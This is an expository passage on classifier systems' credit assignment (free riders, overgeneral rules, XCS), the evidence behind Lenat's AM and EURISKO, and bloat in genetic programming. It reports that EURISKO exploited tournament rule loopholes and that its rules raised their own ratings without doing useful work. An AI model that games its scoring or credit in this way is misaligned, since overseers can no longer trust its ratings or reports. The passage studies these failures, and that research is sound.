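The arithmetic does not settle which rules set up an opportunity. Many rules can be active at once in a classifier system, and a simple way to assign credit is to divide each payment among all the rules that were active just before. A rule can then be a *free rider*, which collects a share by being active at the right time but contributes nothing. This problem is associated with Thomas Westerdale, a computer scientist who analysed the bucket brigade in the 1980s.

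Suppose the animal has a fourth rule that blinks a light whenever the door is open. It acts at the same moment as the walking rule, so the eating rule's payment of 70 now goes half to each. The walking rule settles at a strength of 175, because 20 per cent of 175 is 35, and the blinking rule settles at 175 as well. The walking rule now pays the lever rule only 35, so the lever rule also falls to 175. (This assumes that the blinking rule responds to the open door directly and, like the lever rule, makes its own payment outside the system.)

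The animal still gets its food every time, but the genetic algorithm is now as likely to breed from the useless blinking rule as from the rule that walks through the door. The blinking rule can also make the system abandon a good plan. If the animal has a rule for some mediocre alternative, with a strength of 250, that rule would have lost to the lever rule before the blinking rule appeared, but will usually beat it now.

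The accounts are accurate. The blinking rule was active when the system recorded it as active, and it gave up strength for its bids like any other rule. The loophole is that a rule earns the same credit for being present as for being useful. Conserving strength prevents rules from creating credit from nothing, but it can't ensure that credit goes to the rules that earned it. One way to expose a free rider is to remove it and see whether the animal still eats. This is easy with four rules but much slower with hundreds. It can also mislead when two useful rules can each stand in for the other, because removing either one alone makes no difference.

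### Rules that are right too often to lose

A rule can also gain undeserved influence from its own successes. An *overgeneral* rule applies to more situations than it should, so it is right in some and wrong in others. It is called strong if it has more strength than a correct rule that it competes with. Kovacs, Worthy and Spears (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, call strong overgeneral rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems.

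Suppose an animal faces a fork in two equally common situations. In situation 1, a large meal worth 1000 lies to the left. In situation 0, a small one worth 200 lies to the right. A wrong turn earns nothing. To keep the numbers simple, let a rule's strength be its average reward:

```
Rule          Situation 1    Situation 0    Strength
# → left         1000             0            500
0 → right    does not apply      200           200
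```

The rule "0 → right" has never been wrong, while "# → left" is wrong half the time. In situation 0, the general rule's strength of 500 outbids the correct rule's 200, so the animal turns left and goes hungry. It averages 500 a trial when it could have averaged 600. Some classifier systems give more specific rules an advantage in the bidding, but even doubling the correct rule's bid would raise it only to 400. The genetic algorithm makes this worse because it tends to discard weak rules and may delete the correct one.

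The general rule wins here because the two correct turns earn such different amounts. If situation 1 occurs in a fraction p of trials and its meal is worth L, the general rule averages p × L, so it beats the correct rule in situation 0 whenever p × L exceeds the value of the small meal. With these meals, that happens if situation 1 occurs in more than one trial in five. If both meals were worth 1000, the general rule would still average 500, but the correct rule would earn 1000 and win.

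In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs and colleagues trace strong overgeneral rules to biases in the reward function and give some indication of which reward functions avoid them. They simplified the classifier system drastically, so their analysis is qualitative and doesn't predict how often a working system would fail.

A designer can sometimes give the same reward for every correct action, but this is harder when a task has many steps. Many systems reduce the credit for an action according to its distance from the reward. Correct early actions then receive less credit than correct late ones, even if the designer gives the same reward for every completed task. A rule that does well near the end can therefore have enough strength to be chosen in situations where its action is wrong.

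This is also a loophole. Strength correctly records what each rule has earned, but the system also uses it in bidding to choose the best rule for the present situation, and a high average earned in other situations is poor evidence of which rule that is.

### Rewarding accuracy instead

In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that split strength into separate numbers. XCS chooses actions using each rule's *prediction*, which estimates the reward for taking that rule's action. Its genetic algorithm chooses parents using each rule's *fitness*, which depends on how accurate the rule's prediction has been. Holland's first working classifier system, which he built with Judith Reitman in 1978, had also based fitness largely on how well a rule predicted reward.

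At the fork, "# → left" predicts 500 but receives either 1000 or 0, so it is off by 500 every time. "0 → right" predicts 200 and receives 200. XCS rates a rule as fully accurate if its average error is below a small threshold, often 1 per cent of the largest reward, and the rating falls steeply above that threshold. The general rule, "# → left", therefore has a fitness close to zero, even though it earns more on average.

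XCS also keeps rules that give bad advice, provided they predict the result correctly. One is "0 → left", which correctly predicts a reward of 0. Such rules are useful because XCS estimates the value of each action by averaging the predictions of the rules that recommend it, with more weight for fitter rules. With this rule, the estimate for turning left in situation 0 is close to 0 and the estimate for turning right is 200, so the animal turns right. Until the rule exists, the only prediction for turning left in situation 0 is the general rule's 500, which is still higher than the 200 for turning right. XCS needs the genetic algorithm to produce the missing rule, and enough trials to learn that turning left there earns nothing.

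XCS did well enough to revive interest in classifier systems, which had waned by the early 1990s. Over the next two decades, researchers used it to solve several well-known test problems optimally and applied it to data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records. XCS also dropped the internal messages that Holland's rules had used to trigger one another. Without them, rules had one fewer way to free-ride, but the system also lost a means of building up chains of reasoning.

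Judging rules by accuracy also has a drawback. If the larger and smaller meals both lay to the left, the rule "# → left" would always be correct, but its prediction of 600 would be off by 400 each time, so XCS would favour two separate rules over this one. For this reason, Kovacs and colleagues argue that the two approaches need different definitions of "overgeneral". A rule is overgeneral in a strength-based system if it sometimes recommends the wrong action, and in XCS if it lumps together situations with different rewards. Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Strength or Accuracy?*, and observe that researchers had claimed advantages for XCS without comparing it in detail with the older systems.

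Long sequences of actions also remained difficult for XCS. It passes predictions back from later steps to earlier ones, and a common setting multiplies them by 0.71 at each step. If food is worth 1000, the prediction fifteen steps earlier is 1000 × 0.71¹⁵, or about 6, and predictions for earlier steps lie between 0 and 6. With an error threshold of 10, XCS ignores differences this small, so a rule that turns left in every distant situation can be rated fully accurate even if left is often the wrong way. A lower threshold would distinguish more of these cases, but where rewards vary by chance it would also penalise correct rules, because their predictions can never be exact.

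Jan Drugowitsch and Alwyn Barry tried to carry reward back through long sequences faster by using eligibility traces, a technique from reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from reward and punishment). The program keeps a fading record of the situations it has recently passed through, and each new result updates all of them at once, with the latest changing most. Traces had sped up a learning method closely related to XCS, and they expected a similar gain. But a trace carries back whatever the rules currently predict, so if an overgeneral rule has survived near the end of a sequence, its mistaken prediction also reaches the early steps faster.

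## How far can the record of AM and EURISKO be trusted?

Almost everything known about H59 goes back to a single paragraph by Lenat. Johnson interviewed him, and Miller and Drexler relied on what he had told people, so their versions add little independent support. Most of what is known about how AM and EURISKO behaved while running also comes from Lenat. But other people watched EURISKO's fleets win tournaments, at least one researcher rebuilt AM's methods, and since late 2023 anyone has been able to read Lenat's old code and some of his run logs.

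### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, complained that researchers in artificial intelligence kept building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory in them, which left later work nothing stable to build on. Using AM as their example, they wrote that its performance was impressive but its techniques were "somewhat obscure". They pointed to gaps between Lenat's thesis and the program, and to steps in AM's discoveries that he had not documented.

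The undocumented steps matter because Lenat claimed that a large set of general heuristics had produced the discoveries. If a discovery depended on something outside those heuristics, or on a heuristic that suited only that discovery, it reflects Lenat's preparation more than the method.

Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, looked closely at one such step, AM's move from sets to numbers. Haase worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and had rebuilt much of AM and EURISKO. The step used a procedure called CANONIZE, which takes a strict test and a looser version of it and looks for a way to put objects into a standard form. In symbols, it looks for a function f such that

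```
loose(x, y) is true exactly when strict(f(x), f(y)) is true
```

AM's strict test checked whether two lists were equal, and its loose test checked whether they had the same size. If f replaces every element with the token T, then (A B C) and (X Y Z), which have the same size, both have the standard form (T T T).

According to Haase, AM used CANONIZE only once and could not have used it again, because the procedure recognised only a few predetermined relationships between lists and its output had no structure that it could work on. Lenat, not AM, connected a row of Ts with the idea of a number when he named the concept. Haase does not accuse him of writing CANONIZE to get this result, but a supposedly general procedure that worked only once, at the most celebrated point in the run, is good evidence for Ritchie and Hanna's complaint.

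Haase's work also counts in Lenat's favour. He wrote the first version of his own program, CYRANO, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions, and like AM it got from set theory to numbers and operations on them. The descriptions were good enough for a skilled reader to reproduce some of AM's results, but they didn't settle every detail. Haase writes that AM found the primes after noticing that some factorizations were pairs, whereas in Lenat's list of tasks AM found them by looking for numbers with extremely few divisors.

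Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox PARC replied to Ritchie and Hanna in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They had presented a first version in 1983, and the journal printed a longer one directly after the critique. They credited AM's success to the match between Lisp and mathematics, as Lenat had in his paper on EURISKO, and asked how much of the meaning of AM's concepts was actually in the program. They also suggested that the ad hoc character of the work, which critics disliked, might be one source of its power.

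This large concession explains how AM could have produced real mathematics with weaker heuristics than the thesis had suggested. But it doesn't supply the missing steps, so the complaint about documentation still stands. Neither side showed that AM's results were invented, and Ritchie and Hanna's point didn't depend on showing that.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. But Haase thought Lenat had done more of this work than most researchers in the field, who usually dropped a project after showing a few examples. In *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) observed that very little later work had built on AM, whose behaviour had proved difficult to replicate or extend.

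### The Traveller tournaments

The best evidence for EURISKO comes from Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest within the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships. Game Designers' Workshop, the publisher, ran a six-round knockout tournament in San Mateo, California, on the 4 July weekend of 1981. Lenat entered a fleet designed with EURISKO and won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine for Traveller players, reported the result and printed the full design of the fleet, so the evidence for the victory doesn't depend on Lenat's word.

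Lenat had typed in 146 new concepts, including types of weapon, kinds of damage and the idea of playing a game. He also supplied a starting fleet of about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The organisers had modelled the game mathematically and thought this kind of fleet was the best possible, and most of the other players brought one.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and the old, and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote several design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. Sometimes the results were circular, with fleet A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. EURISKO then kept all the rules involved at a lower Worth and tried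 a very different fleet.

Over many battles, the ships became smaller, slower and more heavily armoured, and a mass of small missile weapons replaced the enormous guns. EURISKO also arrived at the heuristic that the right choice was almost always close to an extreme but not quite at it. Its final fleet had 96 ships, when the rules allowed 100. Lenat describes a typical battle in the tournament:

| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
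|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

EURISKO lost more ships than its first opponent in every exchange, but its fleet was large enough to absorb the losses. In the first exchange, it lost 16 per cent of its fleet and the opponent lost 25 per cent. The fifth exchange ended the battle. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later opponents gave up within a round or two.

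The fleet also included one tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. EURISKO found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a badly designed fleet and the other side could not destroy it. The ship had almost no offensive value, but the rules let a player withdraw damaged ships and repair them. If EURISKO were losing, it could leave the tiny ship alone at the front, repair everything else and in effect restart the battle as many times as necessary. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who surrendered without fighting.

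EURISKO also designed a ship to destroy such ships, in case an opponent had one. It had no armour and would have lost quickly to anything else, but its single large weapon was very easy to aim. Most of the other ships carried one laser just to absorb damage, because the rules for assigning damage were unrealistic. The ship that needed a crew of 99 carried 101 for a similar reason.

These loopholes served Lenat's goal of winning, because EURISKO scored its fleets by simulating battles under the tournament's rules. The score could diverge from that goal only where the simulation was wrong. The organisers, who had expected more conventional fleets, were "chagrined" and changed the rules. For instance, they banned repairing damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless.

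EURISKO's fleet won again at the 1982 tournament in Baltimore. Many of the program's old designs were now illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. Its near-extremes heuristic quickly produced a ship with practically no defence, and that ship made the last opponent resign without firing. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had announced the final rules only a week or so in advance, too late for a fresh search like the first one. If so, EURISKO had learned something that carried over to a changed problem. That claim is more interesting than the victory but harder to check, because the result doesn't show how much of the redesign came from EURISKO's heuristics and how much from Lenat.

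### How the story grew

In a popular version of the 1982 tournament, EURISKO's fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the others down. Nothing in Lenat's 1983 paper supports this. Its account of 1982 is short, so the omission doesn't disprove the story, and such a rule would have suited a fast fleet. But Lenat described the crew trick and the lifeboat with obvious pleasure, so it would be odd for him to leave out something even stranger.

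Lenat writes that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, although people also tell the story as if no human could have thought of such a fleet. His opponent's fleet in the final also had heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, but it lacked the tiny ship and a ship that could destroy it.

The claim that the organisers banned EURISKO is closer to the truth. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers "basically asked us not to compete again" and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. In the paper, which he revised in October 1982, he still looked forward to the 1983 contest and listed its rule changes. The two accounts, both Lenat's, are consistent if the organisers made their request after that revision.

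The numbers are barely plausible too. Johnson reports about 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament, and Lenat says each took 2 to 30 minutes. EURISKO's frame for energy guns is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the contest. One machine running twelve hours a night would have run for about 360 hours in that month, which allows roughly two minutes per battle. Lenat must have used several machines, as he says he sometimes did, or started before he typed in that frame. His own total of 1,300 processor hours dates from 1982.

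### The code turns up

In his thesis, Lenat told readers where AM's files were and added, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" He was much more guarded with EURISKO, and in later decades he told people who asked that he had kept no copy of either program.

In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found*, White_Flame describes how a programmer's search for file names in November 2023 led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Lenat's directories there, which had been behind a password until his death earlier that year, held AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. In 2024 another programmer, seveno4, published a version of EURISKO that runs in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it. White_Flame reports that the code needed "almost no changes".

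EURISKO existed, and it runs, though for forty years hardly anyone outside Lenat's circle could have confirmed this. It is less certain that the surviving files match the programs in the papers. In the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, White_Flame warns that one of AM's main files is much newer than the rest, and that an older version may be necessary. Another file named in the thesis exists only as two later pieces. A reader could compare these files with Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp*, a printout from December 1975 in Stanford's library.

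The EURISKO and Traveller files were mixed together and harder to sort. In *eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a Traveller forum, a player wrote that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. Without it, nobody can rerun the search that produced the fleets.

### What the logs contain

The archive also holds logs of EURISKO's runs, which are better evidence than the papers in one respect, because Lenat did not tidy them for readers. He distinguished tidied records from raw ones in a draft appendix to his thesis, *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), which contains a prose commentary on a long, successful run, a "nice" list of tasks, and an "unadulterated" trace.

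In a log that Lenat (1981) began on 20 March 1981, many tasks carry a note such as "CreditTo H7", which names the heuristic that proposed them. The log also includes some of the code behind these notes. A heuristic called H1 looked for concepts whose specialized versions were occasionally valuable but mostly trash, and proposed a search for better ones. It gave each proposal a priority equal to the average of the concept's Worth and its own. If other rules used the same formula, a rule with a Worth of 999 could give a task on a concept rated 500 a priority of about 750, while a rule rated 300 could give it only 400. A falsely high Worth could therefore give a rule more influence over what EURISKO did next.

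The instruction to credit H1 was part of H1's own code, in a slot that other heuristics could edit. In this log, EURISKO made a changed copy of H1 by altering that slot. The copy, as printed, still credited H1 for the tasks it proposed, because H1's name was written into the code that was copied. Credit in EURISKO could therefore go to the wrong rule through ordinary copying. If Lenat's protected layer already existed, it did not cover this code.

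Another log, which Lenat (1981) started on 24 March, shows a different fault. Both runs include a task to find examples of squaring. In the 20 March run, the task had one reason and a priority of 824. In the 24 March run, the same reason was listed twice and the priority was 924. Another task's priority rose from 412 to 512 in the same way, so repeating a reason seems to have added 100 points.

By then EURISKO had also made six slightly altered copies of H1. When it turned to a heuristic called H5, it printed the same conjecture about H5 six times in a row, numbered differently each time. H1 and most of its copies had probably each produced the conjecture. One of the six led to a kind of task that one of the copies proposed but H1 did not. The resulting task to specialize H5 had sixteen reasons and the highest possible priority, 1000. The equivalent task for H1, which had only one conjecture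 behind it, had received 709.

EURISKO had no new evidence about H5. Copying a rule also copied its vote, so the program counted the same vote several times. This is a modest fault, and perhaps a bug that Lenat soon fixed, but it is similar to the H59 case. In both, a rating went up because of how the system recorded support, while the work stayed the same. The H5 fault is also visible in a raw log, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's retelling.

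H59 does not appear in the opening tasks of either run, where the numbered heuristics go only from H1 to H12. EURISKO named its new rules after their parents at that stage, as in H1-3, so a machine-made rule called H59 probably came from a later version. White_Flame's account of the find and seveno4's instructions for running the program mention neither H59 nor the protected layer. The logs make Lenat's story more believable by showing that credit was recorded as names in editable code, but they don't confirm that the event happened or that his remedy worked.

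One document gives reason for mild suspicion about the other famous bug, the rule that eliminated itself. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a text in Lenat's files, describes a hypothetical heuristic that destroys any unit requiring too many running statistics, and that might eventually apply to itself. Lenat published the story as a real event three years later. He may have predicted something that later happened, which would not be surprising in a program where rules deleted rules. His memory of a messier event may also have been influenced by an example he already liked.

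### What the nightly weeding implies

If Lenat reviewed EURISKO's work every morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, he would have had about 108 chances to remove or reward heuristics over 1,300 hours. His impression, which nobody measured, was that he deserved 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and EURISKO 40%, and that neither could have won alone. He wrote that EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the rest, and caught errors that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before EURISKO corrected them.

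Lenat's interventions were not limited to the mornings. At task 118 of his log of 20 March, someone stopped the program and edited two heuristics by hand. One of them, H2, was meant to remove rules that produced garbage. Among the rules credited with new concepts, it deleted any whose earlier products had all gone unused and whose Worth had fallen to 175 or below. So in the middle of a run, a person was adjusting one of the rules that determined which other rules survived.

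EURISKO is hard to use as an example of a program that drifted on its own, because Lenat's judgment was part of the selection. Each morning he could remove whatever had gone wrong overnight. He published only the failures he noticed and found interesting enough to describe, and he may have deleted many others or very few. The record is therefore not enough to estimate a rate of drift or the program's likely state after 1,300 hours alone.

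Lenat's selection could also have gone wrong. Rewarding the heuristics he understood and liked favours rules that look sensible to a person reading them. Lenat had not noticed the problem with H59 when he first read it, and a less curious reviewer might have rewarded it.

The record supports a narrower claim, that between one review and the next, EURISKO could produce rules that raised their own ratings without doing useful work, or that damaged the rest of the collection, and it had no reliable way to stop them. Evidence about longer periods would have to come from runs without a curator. Lenat never reported one, but now that the program works again, someone could run it unattended for a few hundred hours and count how many such rules appear.

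## Why do evolved programs fill with code that does nothing?

Genetic programming offers evidence that EURISKO's record lacks, because its runs need no curator, other people can repeat them, and the fitness function stays the same throughout. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average program size in a run often stayed about the same for a while and then grew rapidly with no matching gain in fitness, a pattern known as bloat. Growth alone doesn't count as bloat, because most runs start with small random programs that may have to grow before they can solve the problem.

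Much of the extra material consists of *introns*, code that has no effect on a program's output. Peter Angeline, an early researcher in the field, borrowed the name from genetics. The small program below contains two kinds of intron. Its inputs, D0 and D1, are each 0 or 1, and [X] stands for a subtree of any size:

```
          OR
         /  \
       D1    AND
            /   \
         AND    [X]
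        /   \
      D0    NOR
           /   \
         D0     D0
```

NOR outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0, so NOR of D0 with itself is the opposite of D0. D0 and its opposite are never both 1, so the lower AND always outputs 0. The upper AND then outputs 0 whatever the value of X, and the OR outputs D1. The single node D1 would give the same output.

Crossover could replace any part of X, whatever its size, without changing the program's output. Researchers call code like X *inviable code*. The subtree that always outputs 0 is *unoptimized code*. It is just as useless, since a programmer could write 0 in its place, but altering it can change the program's output. If crossover replaced its NOR branch with D0, the subtree would output 1 whenever D0 is 1, and X would then affect the program's output when D0 is 1 and D1 is 0.

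### What growth requires

Crossover moves code between programs, but on average it inserts as much as it removes. If the average size keeps rising, larger programs must be having more children than smaller ones. A result from theoretical biology, *Price's equation*, gives the exact relation. Let s be a program's size and n its number of children, counting each child as the offspring of the parent that supplies its root (the node at the top of the tree). If children are on average as large as their parents, the mean size in the next generation is the mean of n × s divided by the mean of n. Subtracting the present mean gives

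```
change in mean size = mean(n × s) / mean(n) − mean(s)
                    = [mean(n × s) − mean(n) × mean(s)] / mean(n)
                    = Cov(n, s) / mean(n)
```

Cov(n, s) is the *covariance* of children and size, which is positive when larger programs tend to have more children. Take four programs:

| Size | Children | Size × children |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 |
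| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Mean: 25 | Mean: 1 | Mean: 32.5 |

The covariance is 32.5 − 1 × 25 = 7.5, and the mean size rises by the same amount, from 25 to 32.5. The full equation has a second term for the average difference in size between parents and children, but with ordinary crossover this term is zero on average.

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) rewrites an existing equation for program size to show its direct link to Price's result. Any explanation of bloat has to agree with this equation, though the equation doesn't explain why larger programs have more children. It also predicts that bloat should disappear if fitness doesn't influence which programs reproduce.

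In *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), Langdon and Poli tested this with programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness and concluded that selection caused the growth. A companion paper, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1997), reports the same result for programs that changed by mutation. Walter Tackett had already found in 1994 that programs grew faster under stronger selection and didn't bloat when fitness had no effect on selection.

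### Why larger programs have more descendants

The oldest explanation is that introns protect the working code around them. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) traces it to Andrew Singleton, whom Tackett credited with the idea. Most random changes to working code do harm. In a program with 20 nodes that all work, every crossover hits working code, but if the program also has 80 idle nodes, only one crossover in five does. The larger program scores no better than the smaller one, but more of its children work, so it has more grandchildren.

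This predicts that the benefit of idle code should depend on how mutations occur. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023), a study of simulated agents that compete for resources, supports the prediction. Bloat improved fitness when each program could mutate only once, but gave no advantage when each instruction could mutate separately. To see why, suppose a program has 20 working instructions. If exactly one instruction mutates, the working ones all escape 80 per cent of the time in a program of 100 instructions and 98 per cent of the time in a program of 1,000. If each instruction has its own 1 per cent chance of mutating, the working ones all escape with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, however long the program is.

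Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, found strong evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that trees grow because inviable code absorbs harmless crossovers. He barred crossover from inviable code, which stopped that code from spreading. If the explanation were right, the trees should have grown less. They grew more, and Luke concluded that inviable code was a result of tree growth. But the ban applied only to inviable code, and unoptimized code continued to accumulate. Any protection that unoptimized code offered may have become more valuable, because every crossover now landed outside the inviable code.

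Terence Soule and James Foster proposed a second explanation, *removal bias*. Suppose a tree contains an inactive subtree of 5 nodes. A crossover there can remove up to 5 nodes without harm, but removing more also removes working code. The inserted piece can be any size, because anything placed inside an inactive subtree stays inactive. If inserted pieces average 12 nodes, harmless crossovers at this spot add at least 7 nodes on average. Other children lose large pieces, so the average program size across all children doesn't change, but those that lose large pieces are more likely to be broken, and selection discards them.

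Soule and Foster tested two restricted forms of crossover. When a child had to be at least as good as its parent to be accepted, programs still grew, though less than usual. When it had to be strictly better, growth almost stopped. This fits removal bias, which works through children that are larger than their parents and equally fit. Luke objected that the stricter rule kept so many unchanged parents that it might have stalled evolution. But average fitness improved faster under that rule than under ordinary crossover, so stalling can't fully explain the lack of growth.

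Langdon and Poli explain the growth by counting the programs that do the same thing. Suppose programs are trees built from AND, OR, NAND (the opposite of AND) and NOR (the opposite of OR), with six inputs, D0 to D5. Only one tree with a single node outputs D1, but two trees with three nodes do (D1 AND D1, and D1 OR D1), as do 48 trees with five nodes. The number keeps multiplying as trees get larger, so once a run can no longer find better programs, most of the equally good ones it could find are longer ways of writing what it already has. They argue that growth is therefore inherent in using a fixed test on programs of variable length.

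This explanation covers mutation as well as crossover and doesn't depend on any particular kind of intron. But long programs also outnumber short ones among bad programs, and runs without selection didn't bloat, so the greater number of long programs can't explain bloat by itself. Selection must also confine the search to good programs, and changes that shorten a program must be more likely to take it out of that group than changes that lengthen it.

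In *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, Luke (2003) gave a reason why this might happen in trees. A change far from the root usually does less damage, because many other operations lie between it and the output. Larger trees have more points far from the root, and the subtrees below those points tend to be small, so crossover removes little. On this account, trees would grow even if every node had a slight influence on the output, and introns are a result of that growth.

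Programs without a tree structure also bloat, so depth can't be the whole explanation. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) studies linear genetic programming, in which a program is a list of instructions. Programs in its experiments grew steadily even though the operators added or removed an instruction with equal probability. In the paper's mathematical model, larger programs have better expected fitness. The model also allows average size to fall at the very start of a run, while the first fairly good programs are spreading.

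Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli proposed the newest of the main explanations, *crossover bias*, in 2007. Crossover does not change the average size of programs, but it does change the distribution of sizes. If two trees of 21 nodes swap a single node for a subtree of 19, the children have 3 nodes and 39. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones. A tree that has to use six inputs needs at least six nodes for the inputs and five to combine them, so the child with 3 nodes is bound to fail. Selection removes such programs, which raises the average size of those that remain, and crossover then produces more tiny ones.

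Dignum and Poli found that populations bloated more readily when they started with this uneven spread of sizes. The explanation also doesn't depend on introns, but it can't account for growth when programs change only by mutation, as in Langdon and Poli's companion paper.

No single theory is generally accepted, and several of these effects can occur in the same run. In all of them, a large program can have more descendants than a small one without doing the task any better, either because the small program is too small to work or because more of its children are broken.

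### Langdon's long runs

Most experiments on bloat lasted a few hundred generations at most. Langdon wanted to see what happened over tens of thousands. His programs had to solve the *six-input multiplexer*, in which two inputs form a binary number that selects which of the other four to output. A program's fitness was the number of the 64 possible input combinations it got right. Each generation had 500 programs, and each parent was the best of seven drawn at random. The system used crossover without mutation and ended a run early if any program tree reached a million nodes.

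In generation 312 of the first run, every program in the population scored 64 for the first time. Test scores could no longer be used to distinguish between programs, but the trees kept growing. A tree from generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 affected its output. By generation 2,500, the average tree had about 82,000 nodes. The run stopped after 5,355 generations, when a tree reached the limit.

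Programs kept growing because crossover still occasionally broke one. After generation 312, every program scored a perfect 64 in about a third of generations, one program fell short in 28 per cent, and two fell short in 18 per cent. Broken programs never had children. Of the 6,695 broken children that Langdon examined, 90 per cent had a smaller-than-average first parent (the one that supplied the root). Broken children tended to be small too, so removing them raised the average program size.

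The effect is tiny in any one generation. Suppose 499 trees average about 80,000 nodes and a single broken tree has 40,000. If the broken tree leaves no offspring, the average rises by about 80 nodes, or 0.1 per cent, which random variation would easily hide. A 0.1 per cent rise every generation would double the average in about 700 generations.

Among the broken children in these runs, 3,428 were smaller than their first parent and 2,018 were larger, so harmful crossovers tended to remove more code than they inserted, as removal bias predicts. But Langdon found that this effect was much weaker than the tendency of smaller parents to have broken children.

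The protection came mostly from unoptimized code. An AND of two different inputs outputs 1 in only a quarter of cases, so its output carries less information than either input. After many such operations, a deep subtree often gives the same output in all 64 cases, and it usually still does after crossover changes code far below its root. In an average generation among the 500 after generation 312, crossover altered about 498 of the 500 children only beneath the root of a constant subtree, and about 1.9 of those lost fitness, compared with 0.8 of the other two. Crossover outside the protected regions was therefore about a hundred times as likely to reduce fitness.

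Langdon concluded that inviable code alone could not explain why so few children broke. This agrees with Luke's finding, but it also shows that these trees really were protected against crossover. Langdon also considered whether trees might be protected by carrying spare copies of the whole solution, but for thousands of generations there was almost exactly one perfect subtree per tree.

The working code was small and stable. It averaged 497 instructions over the first run and lay near the root, with the constants around it. At generation 4,000, trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but nearly all shared the same 82 working nodes. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, found a similar pattern on five datasets. They extracted the working program by replacing subtrees with smaller ones that gave the same outputs, and the result was much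 smaller than the full tree.

Langdon also proposed a limit to bloat. Growth depends on crossover breaking a few programs, but this happens less often as trees get larger. With 500 children per generation and 497 working nodes per tree, crossover hits working code about 500 × 497 ÷ average tree size times per generation. This falls to once per generation when the average tree has 248,500 nodes. Well above that size, many generations pass with no broken programs for selection to remove, so tree size rises and falls at random.

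To test this, Langdon ran ten populations of 50 programs for 100,000 generations with no limit on size. He expected growth to level off near 25,000 nodes, assuming the working code would be no larger than before. The median of the average sizes was 42,507, which is fairly close. But the largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, and the average tree at the end of each run was no more than 6 per cent of the size of that run's largest. The runs suggest that growth has a limit, though a very loose one. Only two of the ten populations solved the problem, so the runs didn't closely replicate the original experiment.

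With selection switched off altogether, average size again wandered up and down, but nothing stopped it from falling to a single node. Once a population contains only single-node trees, crossover can only swap one node for another, so the trees can't grow back. With selection on, trees that shrank too far would fail the test, and larger ones would take over again.

### Limits and penalties

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on size or depth. John Koza, who developed the tree-based method, imposed a depth limit from the start. In a common version, the system checks each child and, if it is too large, puts a copy of a parent into the next generation instead. But parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so the system copies them unchanged most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Discarding the oversized child and trying again with new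 parents avoids this problem.

Another common remedy, *parsimony pressure*, subtracts a penalty from each program's fitness according to its size:

```
adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size
```

Choosing c is difficult because the right value depends on the problem and can change during a run. If c is too small, the programs still bloat, and if it is too large, selection mostly rewards shortness and the programs become tiny and useless.

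Poli and McPhee used Price's equation to calculate it. Mean size stays constant if adjusted fitness has no covariance with size, and this happens when c equals the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size. In the earlier example, let each program's fitness equal its number of children. The covariance is 7.5. The sizes differ from their mean of 25 by 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) ÷ 4 = 125. The penalty is therefore 7.5 ÷ 125 = 0.06 per node. To turn the adjusted scores into expected numbers of children, the last column adds 1.5 to each, which makes the average 1:

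| Size | Fitness | Adjusted fitness | Expected children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.1 |

The expected mean size in the next generation is (9 + 26 + 21 + 44) ÷ 4 = 25, so growth has stopped. The method recalculates c in every generation. In runs on the six-input multiplexer, the method held the average near 150 nodes for 500 generations, and it could also make the average follow a sine wave.

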